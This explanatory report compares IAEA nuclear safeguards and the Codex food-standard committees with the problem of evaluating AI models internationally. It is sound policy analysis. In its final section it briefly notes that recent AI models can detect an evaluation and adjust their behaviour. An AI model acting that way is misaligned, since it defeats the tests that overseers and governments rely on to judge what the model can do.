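Brazil tested the limits of this approach in 2004, when it was about to open a centrifuge plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. The Arms Control Association reported that inspectors who arrived in April could watch uranium enter and leave, but that Brazil kept many centrifuge parts out of sight. It claimed that its machines were up to 30% more efficient than earlier ones and that competitors could steal the design if inspectors saw it.

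Squassoni and Fite explain in *Brazil as Litmus Test* that Brazil was especially protective of the magnetic bearings that hold the spinning rotor. Brazil reportedly worried that two hours would be too little time to cover them before an unannounced visit, so it wanted permanent screens. The IAEA wanted a better view to make sure nobody was diverting uranium.

Brazil and the IAEA both made concessions. In October Brazil showed inspectors the pipes and valves but kept the other components behind panels. Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) records a further visit in November. Squassoni and Fite describe a compromise that let Brazil screen the bearings in the first part of the plant but required it to redesign the casings for later parts. The IAEA added seals and surveillance where uranium enters and leaves the cascades, and its officials were reportedly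 confident that this would work.

*Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), a critical article in *Science*, warned that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran and for any other NPT member that built such a plant. Brazil was also rumoured to be hiding a design it had secretly obtained from Germany or Pakistan. The screens made these rumours harder to disprove, even though where the machines came from had little to do with whether uranium was going missing. Managed access can therefore answer an inspector's narrow question and still leave other states suspicious.

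### Coded samples

Since the 1990s, inspectors have wiped surfaces in nuclear plants with small cotton cloths and sent the cloths to a laboratory. Work with uranium or plutonium leaves microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away, and the mix of isotopes in a single particle can show that someone enriched uranium far beyond the declared level.

The IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, but it also relies on a Network of Analytical Laboratories, most of which belong to member states. This could be risky, since an American laboratory might be analysing dust from Iran, or a Russian one dust from Ukraine, so the agency replaces the names of the country and plant with a code. It also sends parts of the same sample to more than one laboratory, so a false result from one would probably stand out.

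A laboratory must show that it can do the work before it joins the network, and the checks continue afterwards. In proficiency tests, the agency sends laboratories the same material, whose composition it already knows, and compares their accuracy. It often mixes this material in with real samples so that the analysts cannot take special care over it. There are also international targets for measurement error in bulk uranium and plutonium. According to the IAEA's guide, staff at enrichment plants may mix several samples, split the mixture between certified laboratories, and keep a portion in case somebody disputes the result.

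Accurate laboratory analysis doesn't always establish what happened. In 2003, laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium in samples from sites in Iran. Iran said it had never made any and blamed contamination from second-hand centrifuge parts it had obtained abroad. The IAEA later obtained parts from Pakistan for comparison, and by 2005 the results supported Iran's explanation for most of the particles. Nobody seriously disputed that the particles were there, because several laboratories had found them without knowing where the samples came from.

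### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

All these methods work best on material that a state has declared. Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked the reactor fuel at its Tuwaitha research centre and found none missing. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers. They soon found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons, and parts of the programme were in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

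The earlier inspectors had mostly followed the rules. The accounts they checked were correct but left out most of what mattered, because the secret work was done away from the agreed strategic points they had access to.

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform known as Programme 93+2. According to the IAEA's glossary, the first part used powers the agency already had, while the second needed new legal authority from states. This second part led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a state can add to its existing agreement.

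A state with a protocol has to declare much more, including its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle and its factories for centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit these places, usually with a day's notice. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see any building there within two hours. They can also take samples where they suspect undeclared work. The protocol lets a state request managed access to protect commercial secrets, as long as the agency can still get a credible answer. The UK government (2018) version begins with the duty to protect secrets and keep inspections to the minimum.

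With a protocol in force, the agency can eventually conclude that *all* the nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use, and it first did so in 1999. But the protocol is voluntary. More than 140 states have brought one into force, while Brazil has resisted. One of its diplomats said in 2004 that an open democracy with a good record did not need the extra measures. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 and applied it for a few years at a time, but never ratified it. Iraq's deception inspired the protocol, so it is a serious weakness that the states that cause most concern can stay out.

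### North Korea's discrepancy

In North Korea, inspectors found a discrepancy but could not make the country explain it. In its first declaration to the IAEA, in 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. But the agency's samples of plutonium and waste did not match each other, and the analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. It might have had much more than it admitted.

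The IAEA wanted to examine two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea said they were military and refused. In February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection, which the agency's model agreement allows when a state's information is inadequate. But the state has to agree to the extra access. If it refuses, the Board can declare the matter urgent and call on the state to comply, and can then report it to the UN Security Council.

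North Korea responded by announcing in March that it was leaving the NPT. The treaty lets any member leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. Rosenthal and colleagues recount that North Korea suspended its withdrawal on the 89th day, after talks with the United States. When it decided to leave again in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. It had already said it would expel the last two inspectors, according to the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program*.

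North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors later returned for a time, but according to a September 2022 IAEA report quoted in Hiroshima for Peace, the agency had had no access to any North Korean site since April 2009. The technical system had raised the alarm in 1992, fourteen years before the test. The response depended on governments, and they could not agree on any measure that North Korea feared more than inspection.

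### Other governments' intelligence

Blix based his request partly on American satellite pictures that appeared to show North Korea disguising one of the waste sites. The Board saw them in February 1993. Inspectors had good reason to use the pictures, because they need some idea of where to look for undeclared plants. The IAEA now buys commercial satellite images, but governments can still supply intercepted messages, stolen documents and informants' accounts that it could never gather itself.

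One objection to relying on governments that give inspectors intelligence is that they have their own aims. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency checked the documents before relying on them, found that they were forgeries, and told the Security Council so in March 2003.

Accused states also complain that they cannot answer evidence they are not allowed to see. Iran said this for years about documents on its alleged weapons research, some of which the agency could not hand over because the governments that supplied them objected. Iran called the documents fabrications, while the agency considered them credible overall after comparing them with information from several countries and with its own findings. Outsiders had no way to judge who was right.

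The dispute returned when the IAEA began to tailor its inspections to each country as a whole. Russia and others worried that foreign intelligence would determine which countries got the most attention. The agency now considers only six factors, such as a country's nuclear facilities and how well it cooperates, and says it assesses them objectively. A government's reputation isn't one of the factors, but a tip from another government can still lead inspectors to ask questions.

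### Neighbours as inspectors

Some states accept inspectors from their own region more readily than those from the IAEA. The six founders of the European Community set up Euratom in 1957, and its inspectors work for the European Commission. They deal directly with companies and have stronger powers than the IAEA. If a company breaks the rules, the Commission can withdraw its nuclear material or put the company under outside administration for up to four months. Euratom also covers civilian material in France, a nuclear-armed state where the IAEA visits only selected plants.

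When the NPT was introduced, Euratom's members did not want IAEA inspectors to replace Euratom's own. The recitals of their agreement with the IAEA, as reproduced by Law Insider, record their condition that the agreement leave Euratom's rights and obligations intact. Other countries feared that Europe would in effect inspect itself. The two bodies therefore share much of the work, including equipment and joint visits, but the IAEA makes independent measurements and draws its own conclusions. This duplication is expensive, but without it other countries would have less trust in Europe's assurances.

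Argentina and Brazil went further because they had been rivals. Both had run secret nuclear programmes under military rule, and Brazil's former president José Sarney confirmed in 2005 that its armed forces had once sought a bomb. Civilian governments ended the competition and in 1991 created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, and under an agreement with the IAEA, international inspectors check both.

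Argentine and Brazilian experts have a strong motive to notice cheating by the other country, and they know that a frivolous complaint will invite one in return. ABACC, the two countries' joint nuclear inspection agency, is probably the best evidence that rivals can inspect each other's secret technology. But Squassoni and Fite credit the return of civilian rule with making the change possible, and both governments had decided to stop competing before they let the inspectors in. Nothing in ABACC's record suggests that it could have persuaded the earlier military governments to do the same.

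### Iran since June 2025

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted more inspection than any other country. Inspectors had daily access to its enrichment plants and continuously monitored its uranium mines and mills, according to The Iran Primer's *Problems for IAEA Monitoring in Iran*. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran ended the extra monitoring in 2021, although ordinary inspections continued.

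On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but that morning Israel began bombing Iran, and the United States later joined. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since. In the autumn of 2026 they visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

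The largest worry is Iran's stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks, but inspectors have not checked the stock since the bombing. In its November report, quoted in Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026), the agency called the lack of information "a matter of proliferation concern". The agency says it could resume work at short notice and has asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return.

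The United States, Britain, France and Germany take a harder line. In a joint statement to the Board on 19 November, they accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026). They want Iran to let inspectors back into the damaged sites, which the United States had helped to bomb, and to account for the missing stock.

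Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president is threatening further attacks, particularly on its nuclear facilities. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran also objects to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and wants assurances that nobody will misuse what inspectors learn. It says it remains committed to full inspections once conditions allow, and denies seeking a bomb.

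Iran's fear is reasonable, because an inspector's report on where the uranium is could help an attacker find it, but it doesn't justify refusing access indefinitely. Under the IAEA's model agreement, which Iran's follows, if "unusual circumstances" require a state to limit access for longer, the state and the agency must promptly arrange another way for inspectors to do their job. The agency's offer of gradual measures fits that rule much better than either Iran's position or a demand for everything at once.

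Delay also damages the evidence. If inspectors eventually return and count 400 kg, they may be unable to tell whether the bombs buried the other 40.9 kg, almost exactly one significant quantity, or somebody moved it.

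## How does Codex turn confidential company data into shared food standards?

Companies voluntarily send unpublished safety studies to the expert committees behind the Codex Alimentarius, so the committees do not need the IAEA's rights of entry. The experts cannot recommend a limit on pesticide residues without data, and a pesticide maker gains a lot from an internationally agreed limit because farmers who use its product can then export their crops more easily.

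In Codex, independent experts judge how much of a substance people can safely eat, and governments then decide whether to adopt a limit. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the assembly of governments that adopts the standards, has written this "functional separation" of risk assessment and risk management into its rules. Unlike the governments that approve IPCC summaries, Codex delegates take no part in the experts' evaluation.

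### The two expert committees

The UN's food agency (FAO) and its health agency (WHO) run two expert committees and choose their members. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), which first met in 1956, evaluates additives, contaminants and residues of veterinary drugs. The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) has evaluated pesticides since 1963. Neither committee is part of Codex, so the Codex Commission can ask them to re-evaluate a substance but cannot change their evaluations.

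Between 15 and 35 experts attend each JMPR meeting, according to WHO's *Food safety* (2016). They work for universities or national agencies but take part as individuals. The WHO group works out a safe dose, and the FAO group estimates how much of the pesticide stays on food. At the 2025 meeting, which took place in January 2026, the experts evaluated 38 pesticides, as the nut and dried fruit trade body INC reported in *FAO/WHO* (2026).

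### What companies hand over

An evaluation begins with a public call for data. In June 2026 JECFA issued one for PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals that get into food. The call, WHO's *Food Contaminants* (2026), asks for detailed laboratory reports, including results for individual animals, and says that summaries are not enough. Anyone may submit published or unpublished work.

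Most of the evidence on a pesticide comes from its manufacturer, because national regulators make the company pay for safety tests before it can sell the product. The company feeds the chemical to rats and mice for up to two years, looks for birth defects and genetic damage, and measures residues on crops in field trials. It seldom publishes the full reports. JMPR's experts read these original studies as well as the company's dossier, the scientific literature and data from governments, according to FAO and WHO's *Pesticide residues in food* (2025). They can therefore notice an unfavourable result that the company played down in its summary.

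The PFAS call promises to safeguard confidential studies and to use them only for JECFA's evaluation. Other calls promise less protection. WHO's *Call for data on the impact of freezing temperatures*, for a study of microbes in frozen food, offers it only "to the extent possible without compromising the work of FAO and WHO".

After each meeting, FAO and WHO publish the committee's conclusions and a detailed summary of the studies, known as a monograph. Outsiders can read which tests the experts relied on, what doses the animals received, how the animals responded and why the experts chose a particular safe dose. But they cannot get the full company reports from the committee, so they usually cannot repeat the statistical analysis.

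This protects the company from competitors more than from bad publicity. A rival that makes the same chemical may want to use the company's expensive tests to get its own product approved. JMPR therefore tells national regulators in its reports not to approve a product on the basis of the published evaluation unless they have the underlying data or the owner's permission. The company can disclose the dose at which its test rats fell ill and still keep most of the study's commercial value.

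### From a rat to a bunch of grapes

Suppose that rats given 5 mg of a pesticide per kilogram of body weight each day show no harmful effects, while rats on the next dose up, 20 mg, develop liver damage. The experts take 5 mg as the no-effect dose and usually divide it by 100. A factor of ten allows for people being more sensitive than rats, and another factor of ten allows for some people being more sensitive than others:

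*5 mg ÷ (10 × 10) = 0.05 mg per kilogram of body weight a day*

This is the "acceptable daily intake", the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk. For a 60 kg adult, it is 3 mg a day. The factor of 100 is a convention, and the experts can change it if the evidence is unusually good or poor.

The limit for each food comes from field trials. Researchers apply the pesticide at the highest rate that national rules allow and measure what is left at harvest. If nearly all the grapes contain less than 2 mg per kilogram, the experts might recommend 2 mg as the maximum residue limit. They then estimate how much of the pesticide people would eat. If the median residue is 0.5 mg per kilogram, someone who eats 200 g of grapes a day takes in 0.1 mg, a thirtieth of the daily allowance. They add the residues from all the other foods treated with the pesticide, and check separately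 that a single large portion would not cause harm.

A residue above the limit is therefore a sign that a farmer has misused the pesticide, but it may not be dangerous. Grapes with twice the permitted residue would give the same person 0.8 mg, still far below 3 mg.

### The eight steps

Governments take over once the experts have made their recommendation. The Codex procedure has eight steps:

1. The Commission decides to develop a standard. For pesticides and veterinary drugs, governments agree a priority list of substances for the experts to evaluate.
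2. The Codex secretariat prepares a draft. For residues, it circulates the limits that JMPR or JECFA has recommended.
3. Governments and observer organisations comment, including on the effect on their economic interests.
4. A specialist committee of governments considers the comments and may amend the draft.
5. The Commission adopts it as a draft standard.
6. Governments and observers comment again.
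7. The committee considers the new comments.
8. The Commission adopts the final standard.

In June 2026, for example, the pesticides that JMPR had evaluated in January were at the third step, and the Codex Committee on Pesticide Residues' *Request for comments on the MRL recommendations arising from JMPR (2025)* (2026) invited members to respond. The Commission can skip the second round of comments if two-thirds of those voting agree, which helps it get through a lot of routine work. At its 2012 session it adopted more than 270 limits for 19 pesticides, according to the American delegation's account, USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012).

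The Commission has to try for consensus, but if that fails it can decide by a simple majority, which the IPCC can't do. A government that dislikes a limit can also have its objection recorded and let the others go ahead. At a recent session of the pesticide committee, the EU and Switzerland objected in this way to a limit for the insecticide phosmet on dried cranberries, citing risks to their consumers, but the committee still recommended it, INC reported.

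### How a voluntary standard came to matter

Codex standards have no legal force until a country puts them into its own law, according to Codex Alimentarius' *About Codex texts*. Countries could ignore them with few consequences until January 1995, when the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, came into force.

Article 3 of the WTO's Sanitary and Phytosanitary (SPS) Agreement requires members to base their measures on international standards where these exist, and the agreement names Codex as the source for food safety. If a country's rules conform to a Codex standard, the WTO presumes they are lawful. A country can set stricter rules if it has a scientific justification, which in practice means a proper risk assessment. An exporting country that thinks a food ban is protectionist can challenge it before a WTO panel.

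The first big test was over beef. The European Community had banned growth hormones for cattle and, since 1989, had refused imports of meat from treated animals. JECFA had found the residues safe when farmers used the hormones properly. In July 1995, six months after the SPS Agreement took effect, the Codex Commission adopted standards for five of the hormones by 33 votes to 29, with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada soon challenged the European ban at the WTO.

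The United States and Canada won. The WTO's appeal judges ruled in January 1998 that a government may aim for more protection than a Codex standard provides, but they found that the European ban on hormone-treated beef did not rest on an adequate risk assessment. Europe kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to retaliate with tariffs on $116.8 million of European trade a year, and Canada on 11.3 million Canadian dollars. The dispute eased after 2009, when the EU agreed to let in more hormone-free beef without duty.

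So a rich importer could defy the standard and accept the penalty. A small country that depends on food exports would find this much harder. The threat of a penalty has weakened for everyone since December 2019, when the WTO's appeals body lost its quorum after the United States had blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can now leave the ruling unresolved by appealing, because the appeals body can't hear the case.

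### The growth-drug votes

The new legal weight of Codex standards gave governments more reason to fight over them. The closest vote was over ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. JECFA had repeatedly found that the drug's residues were safe at the recommended limits. According to Food Safety News' *Codex votes 69-67 to advance ractopamine limits for beef and pork*, large meat exporters, including the United States, Brazil and Canada, wanted those limits adopted because a Codex limit would make it easier to challenge countries that allowed no residues.

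In July 2012, after years without consensus, Ghana asked the Commission for a vote on the ractopamine limits, and the EU asked for a secret ballot. Members agreed to the secret ballot by 92 to 41, decided by 68 to 64 to vote on adoption, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* reports seven abstentions. The EU, which casts a vote for each member state present, opposed the limits along with China, India, Russia and others, according to the Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012).

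The American Institute in Taiwan (2012), which represents the United States there, argued that the EU's objection was political and that the EU had looked for a scientific rationale after blocking the limits. The EU had said openly that it opposed giving animals drugs just to make them grow. But its scientific doubts had some basis, because JECFA's safe intake relied on a study of six healthy men, which the EU's food safety authority considered too little evidence to set a limit.

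Few governments changed their position after the vote. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) repeated the EU's opposition within days, and both the EU and China kept their bans. By early 2013, Russia's demand for ractopamine-free meat had shut out most American beef and pork. In 2019 the American pork producers Tyson and JBS moved to stop using the drug, which made it easier for them to sell pork to China.

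Codex went through a similar fight over zilpaterol, another growth drug for cattle. In 2022 its supporters tried to skip the remaining steps and finish in one session, which required a two-thirds majority of 87 votes. They got 84, according to Agri-Pulse's *US gets partial victory in vet drug battle with EU, China*. A year later the Commission adopted the limits by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions.

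By then, members accepted JECFA's safety assessment almost unanimously, according to Leprêtre (2024), a food regulation specialist who described the session. Thailand and some others accepted it but wanted limits for more of the animal organs that their people eat. The EU and China still opposed adoption. The division of labor between experts and governments had worked as intended, because countries that agreed on the risk could vote differently on what to do about it. Codex rules also let a government that agrees with the science "abstain from acceptance" of the standard.

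Such a dispute can also last many years. By 2012, the limits for rBST, a hormone that makes cows produce more milk, had been held at the eighth step for 17 years. Supporters said no safety question remained, while opponents raised concerns about animal welfare and the possible spread of antibiotic resistance. The Commission asked JECFA to review the drug again.

### Glyphosate and the companies' influence

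Critics of Codex worry more about the experts' dependence on industry than about votes. This concern intensified over glyphosate, the weedkiller that Monsanto sold as Roundup. In 2015 the WHO's cancer agency, IARC, classified it as "probably carcinogenic". JMPR re-evaluated it in May 2016 and concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people through their diet.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because IARC asks whether a substance could cause cancer at some level of exposure, while JMPR asks whether the amounts in food are likely to do so. Even JMPR could not rule out that very high doses of glyphosate caused cancer in mice. IARC also considered only public studies, while JMPR had confidential company studies as well.

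Two scientists involved in the judgement held positions in the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI), a scientific body that takes industry money. Alan Boobis, who co-chaired the JMPR meeting, was vice-president of ILSI's European branch, and Angelo Moretto, who helped draft the meeting's report, sat on the board of another ILSI institute. ILSI's group had received $500,000 from Monsanto and $528,500 from a pesticide trade association in 2012, according to a Guardian article reproduced in GMWatch's *UN/WHO panel in conflict of interest row over glyphosate cancer risk* (2016). Greenpeace pointed out that even the EU's food safety authority did not allow scientists with ILSI ties on its panels.

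The WHO replied that the experts' work for ILSI was unpaid and that none of them led the organisation, although one was a vice-president of its European branch. It said it excluded anyone who had consulted for industry, or personally received industry research grants, on a substance under review. An expert who had handled a substance for a national regulator could not lead its evaluation at JMPR. The WHO had also published the experts' names and biographies for comment, but it kept their declarations of interests confidential.

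The WHO's rules on conflicts of interest are sensible, but keeping experts' declarations secret undermines them. Toxicologists who know pesticides well will often have worked with the companies that make them, so banning everyone with industry ties would exclude useful people. Readers need to see the declarations to judge whether the WHO is allowing the right ties.

The committees have a better defence for using unpublished studies. Regulators require manufacturers to pay for the tests, so ignoring the results would exclude much of the best evidence. Some of the results are also unfavourable to the companies. Two unpublished mouse studies of glyphosate that European regulators had seen reportedly showed a significant trend in kidney tumours. But such results are also a good reason to let other scientists see the data.

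The EU has moved toward disclosure. In 2019 one of its courts overturned the food safety authority's refusal to release glyphosate cancer studies. Since March 2021 the authority has had to publish most of the studies behind a new application at an early stage, with exceptions for trade secrets. JECFA was still promising the older kind of confidentiality in its 2026 call for PFAS data. The European rule suggests that the international committees could publish more, though unlike the EU they can't offer companies access to a large market in return.

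Industry representatives also attend when governments decide on standards. In 2012 the American delegation to the Commission had 13 advisers from government and eight from outside it. AASV, an association of swine veterinarians, reported that a representative of the National Cattlemen's Beef Association was in Rome for the ractopamine vote and welcomed the result. Industry groups can also attend as observers, who may speak but not vote, but advisers inside a delegation can influence how their government votes.

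### Host countries and poorer members

Codex spreads the cost of its committees by asking governments to host them. Each host pays for its committee's meetings and appoints the chair. France hosts the committee on general principles, the Netherlands hosts contaminants and Canada hosts food labelling, according to a list from the Turkish Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry. China has hosted the committees on food additives and pesticide residues since 2006, so Chinese officials chair much of the discussion of JECFA's and JMPR's recommendations. The United States hosts the committees on food hygiene and veterinary drugs.

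A host gains prestige and some influence over how a meeting runs, but it cannot force a result. The limits for ractopamine passed through the American-chaired committee on veterinary drugs, then stayed at the final step for two years despite strong American support. Some hosts share sessions with another country. Codex's secretary told the pesticide committee that this made meetings more accessible, according to Codex Alimentarius' *CCPR56 / Pesticides session opens with declarations of unity and cooperation*.

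Poorer countries have a lot to gain from taking part. Many cannot afford their own safety assessments and rely on Codex instead, as the Office of the US Trade Representative said when it argued for the ractopamine limits. In the zilpaterol debate, some developing countries that did not permit the drug wanted a limit to help them control imported meat. But Codex's regular budget does not cover delegates' travel to its sessions.

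FAO and the WHO set up a trust fund in 2003 that at first mainly paid for officials from developing countries to attend meetings. Since 2016 a second fund has supported multi-year projects to train staff and build up national Codex offices. This work is slower than funding travel, but a delegate can do little at a meeting if nobody at home has studied the drafts.

### The American exit from the WHO

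On 22 January 2026, the United States announced that it had completed its withdrawal from the WHO, after stopping its funding and recalling its staff (HHS, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* reported that the United States had provided about 20% of the agency's operating budget and left $278 million in unpaid dues. The WHO says the withdrawal is incomplete until the United States pays.

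The United States is still a member of Codex, which is open to members of either FAO or the WHO. In May 2026 the U.S. Codex Office used its *International Standard-Setting Activities* (2026) to ask the American public for comments on standards under consideration, and American officials had prepared for a committee session in Malaysia that February. The United States did give up hosting the committee on processed fruits and vegetables. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Procedural Manual 31st Edition* (2026) records that South Korea has taken over that committee, which had been inactive since 2020.

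The larger risk is to the scientific advice. The WHO organises the toxicology for both expert committees and administers the trust fund. The United States no longer helps to fund the WHO's share of this science, though it can still vote on every limit based on it. The United States and the EU had already jointly warned in 2012 that the committees needed more money, and the Codex Commission considered taking some from non-government sources. That could worsen the conflict of interest that critics complain about. FAO said in 2026 that it had increased its own investment in Codex.

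## How far do these three precedents fit AI?

AI institutes could not copy any of the three bodies in full. The IPCC works from published evidence, IAEA inspectors measure physical material, and Codex experts assess products that can stay on sale for decades. AI evaluators have to test private models that companies replace every few months.

| | IPCC | IAEA safeguards | Codex | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
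| What the experts measure or judge | Published evidence | Amount and enrichment of nuclear material | Safe doses and residues on food | What a model can do and tends to do |
| Who holds the information | Mostly public | States and plant operators | Manufacturers | A few companies, mainly in the United States and China |
| How fast the subject changes | Over decades | Slowly; plants take years to build | Slowly; a pesticide can sell for decades | New models every few months |
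| What members gain | A say in the text and a shared set of facts | Civilian nuclear technology and reassurance about rivals | Easier exports and safety assessments | Shared methods and occasional joint tests |
| What happens to a member that refuses | It loses its say in the text | The Board can report it to the Security Council | Another country can challenge its rules at the WTO | Nothing |

### No equivalent of 8 kg

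AI evaluators have no threshold equivalent to the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium. Governments have not agreed, for example, whether a score of 60% on a set of questions about nerve agents is too high, and a better prompt might raise the same model's score to 70%.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has usually relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against an objective standard. For example, a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off, but no instrument can make a comparable measurement of an AI model.

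Recent models can also detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, whereas plutonium's mass does not change when it is inspected. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem.

Even a sound result can be hard to interpret. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer biology questions well and still be little use to an amateur trying to make a weapon. Righetti prefers tests that could persuade a sceptical minister, such as a controlled trial of whether novices do better with the model's help.

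Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is AI's closest equivalent to a significant quantity. Regulators can count it, and more compute has tended to produce more capable models. But the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set the threshold for regulation anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range.

Any figure would also go out of date much faster than one for the amount of plutonium in a bomb. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years.

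### Copies, companies and speed

Material accounting would not detect the theft of a model. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the opening and closing stocks still match, whereas stealing plutonium leaves a gap in the balance. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) suggests logs of access and use as the AI equivalent of nuclear accounts. Logging is better than counting copies, but it only covers copies still under the developer's control, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are online.

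Few companies build frontier models, which would make inspection easier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that international oversight could focus on five to ten of them. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while each of the specialised goods that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers.

But this concentration also makes the relationship between members very unequal. Argentina and Brazil could open their nuclear plants to each other, whereas Kenya has no frontier developer to open to American inspectors in exchange for being allowed to inspect OpenAI.

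The IPCC's cycles of five to eight years would be far too slow for testing individual models. The UK institute found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every five months. If that continued for five years, the length would double twelve times, a roughly 4,000-fold increase. The trend may well not last that long, but after even two years of it, a report would describe models that few people still used.

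AI assessors also have much less science to work with. The IPCC's latest report on the physical science of climate change drew on 14,000 papers, according to Ho and colleagues, who warn that an AI panel would lack a similarly robust discipline to protect it from political pressure. A delegate who wants to weaken a sentence about climate sensitivity has to argue with decades of research, but one who objects to a sentence about AI deception could probably find a respectable scientist who agrees.

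### What the problems have in common

The centrifuge hall is still a useful precedent. AI companies want to protect their weights and training methods much as Urenco wanted to protect its rotors, and inspectors can answer some questions without seeing either. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. A detector on a centrifuge pipe similarly gives only a "go/no-go" answer.

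Codex has long dealt with another problem that AI institutes face, how to use evidence from a company with a stake in the result. Its experts ask for the results from individual animals in pesticide tests, and AI evaluators could similarly ask for individual transcripts. But national regulators require the pesticide tests, so the data exist whether or not the experts ask for them. AI developers have much more freedom to decide which tests to run.

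Rival states can also share an interest in preventing accidents. The United States has at times cooperated on nuclear safety with Russia and China. Jeffrey Ding studied those efforts and found that complex safety technologies were harder to share than simple ones, because explaining them required close technical cooperation and risked exposing sensitive information (covered in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). With AI, rivals might similarly be able to discuss how to run a test long before they can discuss how to secure a particular model.

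### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

In mid-2023, academics, companies and political leaders, including the UN secretary-general, proposed an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Critics made three main objections, which Belfield tries to answer.

Some critics say that governments do not agree on the danger of AI, whereas they did agree on the danger of nuclear weapons when they founded the IAEA in 1957. Belfield replies that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that evaluations will supply the missing evidence about how serious the threat is.

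The objection also makes the nuclear case sound easier than it was. The danger of the bomb was clear after Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union still rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. One study in Hatz's review concludes that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Agreement on the danger was not enough, so better evaluations alone are unlikely to produce a treaty.

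Other critics say that inspectors cannot control AI because it is intangible software. Belfield answers that even if a finished model is intangible, training it takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, which inspectors can monitor. Later work partly supports this. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders could detect a hidden facility once it has about 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, or their equivalent. It cautions that the estimate rests on a single analysis and that researchers have not studied active concealment enough.

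Smaller projects are harder to find. AI research needs relatively few chips, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), and chips and data centres are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint. Belfield concedes that the case for monitoring compute would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

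The reply about hardware is also incomplete for an evaluation network. An inspector who finds undeclared plutonium has found the dangerous material itself. Finding 10,000 chips in a data centre could show that a model exists, but someone would still have to test the model to learn what it can do.

The third objection is that the IAEA failed. Belfield says most assessments judge it remarkably successful, and notes that its early safeguards covered only research and small power reactors but later became much more intrusive. But critics can point to Iraq, North Korea and now Iran. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* adds that states with a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies from punishment.

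IAEA inspections failed in Iraq, but in North Korea they worked and governments failed to act. An AI body could avoid some inspection failures by looking beyond what companies declare. It would be no better at dealing with a government that refuses to cooperate, since the IAEA depends on states' consent and, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, an AI version would too.

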